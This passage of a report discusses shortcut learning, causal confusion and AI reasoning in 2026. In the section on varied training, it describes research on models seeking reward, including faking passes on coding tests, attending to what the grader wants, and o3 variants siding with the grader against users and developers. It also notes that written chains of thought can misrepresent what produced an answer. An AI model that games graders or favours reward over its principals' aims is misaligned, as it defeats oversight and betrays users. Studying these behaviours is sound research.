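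More recent work suggests that the tie may not settle the question. If Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues are right about the usual benchmarks, a method that removed reliance on spurious correlations would gain little on most of them. Kostin and colleagues' result suggests that stable features matter most when the new population is very different. So ordinary training is a sensible default when the change is mild or unknown, but a special method has a better chance of helping when the developer knows which correlation is likely to reverse.

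### What varied training has in common

According to Lambert's *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (2026), developers now train language models with reinforcement learning across roughly a million varied environments, such as coding tasks with automatic tests.

Variety of this kind discourages narrow habits. If 10,000 training episodes are split evenly among ten environments, a learner has 1,000 episodes in which to practice a habit that works in only one environment. If they are split among 1,000 environments, it has ten. In either case, it can use all 10,000 to practice a strategy that works everywhere.

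Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across environments, which may include seeking reward. Doing the task as intended earns reward in many environments, but so does working out what the grader will reward, and this may also succeed in some environments where doing the task as intended does not.

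*Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model. Even if reasoning about reward is very rare at the start, enough variety can make it dominate by the end. The rarer it is at first, the more variety this takes. A comment on *Physics of RL* makes explicit that the result assumes what a model learns about a general strategy in one environment carries over to the others.

A model can seek reward without exploiting a flaw in the grader. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that could fake a pass on its coding tests but writes proper code because it suspects that another grader would notice. The model produces the right code by attending to the grader, which is very close to how Clever Hans gave right answers by attending to the questioner. The grader's approval is a real regularity of the training process that goes with the right behaviour. Unlike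 most shortcuts in this report, it is neither simple nor tied to one data set.

Ordinary examples can't show whether a model is seeking reward or trying to do what the user wants, since the grader usually rewards what the user wants. Højmark and colleagues therefore taught versions of OpenAI's o3 model that the grader wanted one thing and users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in reinforcement learning sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this training, and did not find the effect. The two results suggest that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking but does not always do so. They don't show that variety is the cause, because the models and their training differ in many other ways.

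### The argument that scale is not enough

In 2022 Robert Kirk and David Krueger argued that models that learn mainly by minimising average error on a fixed dataset could confuse correlation with cause even if they were larger and trained on more data.

Their example concerns shorts and ice cream. People wear shorts and buy ice cream when the sun shines, but the data don't record the weather. On a sunny day, someone in shorts buys ice cream with probability 90%, and on a dull day with probability 25%. Let *s* be the share of shorts-wearing days that are sunny. The model can then only learn

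$$P(\text{ice cream} \mid \text{shorts}) = 0.9\,s + 0.25\,(1-s)$$

If *s* is 80% in one town and 20% in another, the right figures are 77% and 38%. A model trained on equal amounts of data from both, with nothing to show which town each record came from, learns 57.5%. This is wrong in both towns, and more data with the same mix would only make the estimate more precise. Adding data from the place where people will use the model doesn't help unless the model can tell those data from the rest.

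The problem gets worse when someone uses the model to choose actions. A seller who follows the learned correlation between shorts and ice cream sales might hand out shorts to sell more ice cream, which would break the correlation. Kirk and Krueger thought this problem was more likely to stop models reasoning with human concepts than to stop them becoming highly competent. They were also unsure to what extent further training would correct it.

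*OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence*, a comment on Kirk and Krueger's essay, objects that a neural network can infer causes that nobody recorded. If shorts, sunscreen and ice cream often appear together, the network could represent something like sunshine. Kirk and Krueger's side replied that without interventions or labels identifying where the data came from, the network could not determine which of its inferred causes was right.

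Both sides are partly right, as another invented example shows. Suppose people in shorts carry sunscreen on 80% of sunny days and 10% of dull ones. When someone in shorts is carrying sunscreen, the chance of sun is 97% in the first town and 67% in the second, so the chances that they buy ice cream are about 88% and 68%. Taking sunscreen into account cuts the gap between the towns from 39 percentage points to 20. Further clues, such as the town's name or the month, could reduce it much more. But predicting sales from such clues is still different from knowing whether shorts cause them.

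Another reply is that a large model must compress very varied data, and that a confused account of causes compresses it less well than the right one. This argument holds when the structural rule gives the shorter description. But Marty and colleagues' calculation showed that more data can favour a longer rule that also uses the source of each example, as a hospital classifier might.

The strongest reply is that people have written a lot about causes. A language model can learn from text that the sun explains why people both wear shorts and eat ice cream, and it can learn the results of experiments the same way. But it must then use that knowledge in other predictions. *Unveiling Causal Calibration* (Englberger and Dhami, 2026) tested whether models combine statistics stated in a text with statistics they must infer from examples. Larger models seemed to store the two partly together, while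 smaller ones were less able to combine them. This suggests that scale can help written knowledge affect behaviour, although the test covered statistics rather than causes.

Developers have also changed how they train models since 2022. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning now uses more computing than the initial training on text, so scaling no longer means just training on a fixed data set. This weakens Kirk and Krueger's argument against current systems but doesn't remove the underlying problem, since the model that searched the web for maths problems was also acting and receiving rewards.

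### The record of 2026

Current models have solved open problems, which is hard to explain by memorised answers. In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous question about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart. By early December, AI had contributed to so many results that *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, by djbinder on LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months.

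No training text contained these proofs. A proof is also particularly good evidence because its steps have to establish the result, whatever process produced them. A classifier can label every cow correctly by relying on the grass in the picture, but a proof with invalid steps fails even if the theorem is true.

ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to experimenting. It puts a model into unfamiliar environments without instructions, so the model has to act to learn how they work and what the goal is. When the test appeared in March 2026, people could solve all the environments and leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, and 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2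 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

A learner limited to correlations between fixed inputs and labels would not do this well, so the scores are strong evidence that neural networks can work out unfamiliar rules. They are weaker evidence about scale alone, because these models also had reinforcement learning, time to reason and chances to act. The gap between Astra's two scores shows that the setup matters too. Developers may also have trained their models on similar games, which could teach habits that help with this style of puzzle without teaching the models to find structure elsewhere.

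The same year also produced the car wash answers, in which most of the models that Wunderlich tested recommended walking.

### How success and blunders can coexist

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026) describes the dispute over how to explain this. Much of it is about a reasoning model's chain of thought, the text the model writes before it answers.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a researcher at Arizona State University, thinks that this text mainly helps a model retrieve something useful from what it has learned. He calls this "approximate retrieval" and places it between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to the former. He compares it to muttering to yourself to jog your memory. In mathematics and programming, a model can learn from many attempts because a program can check the results. On this view, a model could combine familiar steps into a new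 proof without a general method of reasoning.

Several experiments support this view's claim about reasoning text. Kambhampati's group replaced a model's correct reasoning text with wrong or irrelevant text, and its performance on a formal task did not suffer. Researchers at New York University found that rows of dots could sometimes replace the written steps. A study of open reasoning models found that 30% to 60% of the steps had very little effect on the answers to maths questions.

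These results show that a model's written reasoning can be a poor guide to what produced its answer. They are much weaker evidence that the model didn't reason at all. The small network that learned addition modulo 113 wrote no steps but calculated the answer with sines and cosines. A language model could likewise do part of a structured calculation internally while its text describes something else.

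Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects much of the criticism. He says a well-known failure reported by researchers at Apple came from a quirk in how developers trained earlier models, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have it. He also says the model reasoned as a person would in the unit distance proof, and that anyone can read its chain of thought. Quanta Magazine adds that OpenAI released a summary that two experts had rewritten with another model's help, so the published text is useful for understanding the proof but is poor evidence of how the model found it.

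Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute accepts that the reasoning text improves results, but thinks it may not reflect what happens inside the model. In a study of visual puzzles, she found that models could score well by using surface shortcuts. She compares reasoning models to AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which is useful although nobody fully understands the associations it relies on. People may not need to know how a model reached a result they can check, but she argues that they need the right answer for the right reason when they can't check it. She also argues, in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition.

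Tal Linzen, who works at New York University and Google, states the practical requirement without using the word "reasoning": a system should be able to apply a procedure reliably. Proving one difficult theorem shows that a model can reach a correct result at least once, but a reliable model also gets easy cases right, including those where a familiar cue suggests the wrong answer.

In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, the philosopher David Freeborn (2026) tries to define "understanding" precisely enough to cover both the successes and the failures of neural networks. He describes how people find it hard to believe that a network understands nothing when it succeeds remarkably, but doubt that it understands anything when it makes a foolish mistake.

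On his account, a system understands a property of the world when its internal model follows real regularities, is stably connected to the world, and produces reliable predictions. A regularity is real if a short description captures the data better than a list of every case and predicts other cases clearly better than chance. Understanding comes in degrees, with pure memorisation at the bottom.

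Freeborn argues that neural networks often meet this standard, but in a fractured way. They have many pieces of knowledge that work locally and few general principles that connect them. Their internal variables often don't match the natural variables of the subject. The language models that answered "226 − 68" with a collection of partial rules fit this description well, as does the network that predicted planetary orbits accurately but could not supply the force. He leaves large language models to be treated separately because they raise the further question of whether understanding language gives them an understanding of the world.

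The account makes it less surprising that one system can prove a theorem and also tell someone to walk to a car wash to get their car washed. Success in one area depends on pieces that may be missing in another, or that a salient cue may override there. The account is still incomplete because it does not predict which pieces a given model will lack.

Freeborn's standard also has trouble with the cow on the grass. The rule that grass means cow is short, follows a real regularity and is right 95% of the time on familiar photographs, so a learner that uses it seems to have some degree of understanding by this standard. That degree is low because the rule works on only a narrow range of photographs. The standard therefore depends, like Richens and Everitt's theorem, on how widely someone varies the conditions before judging the learner.
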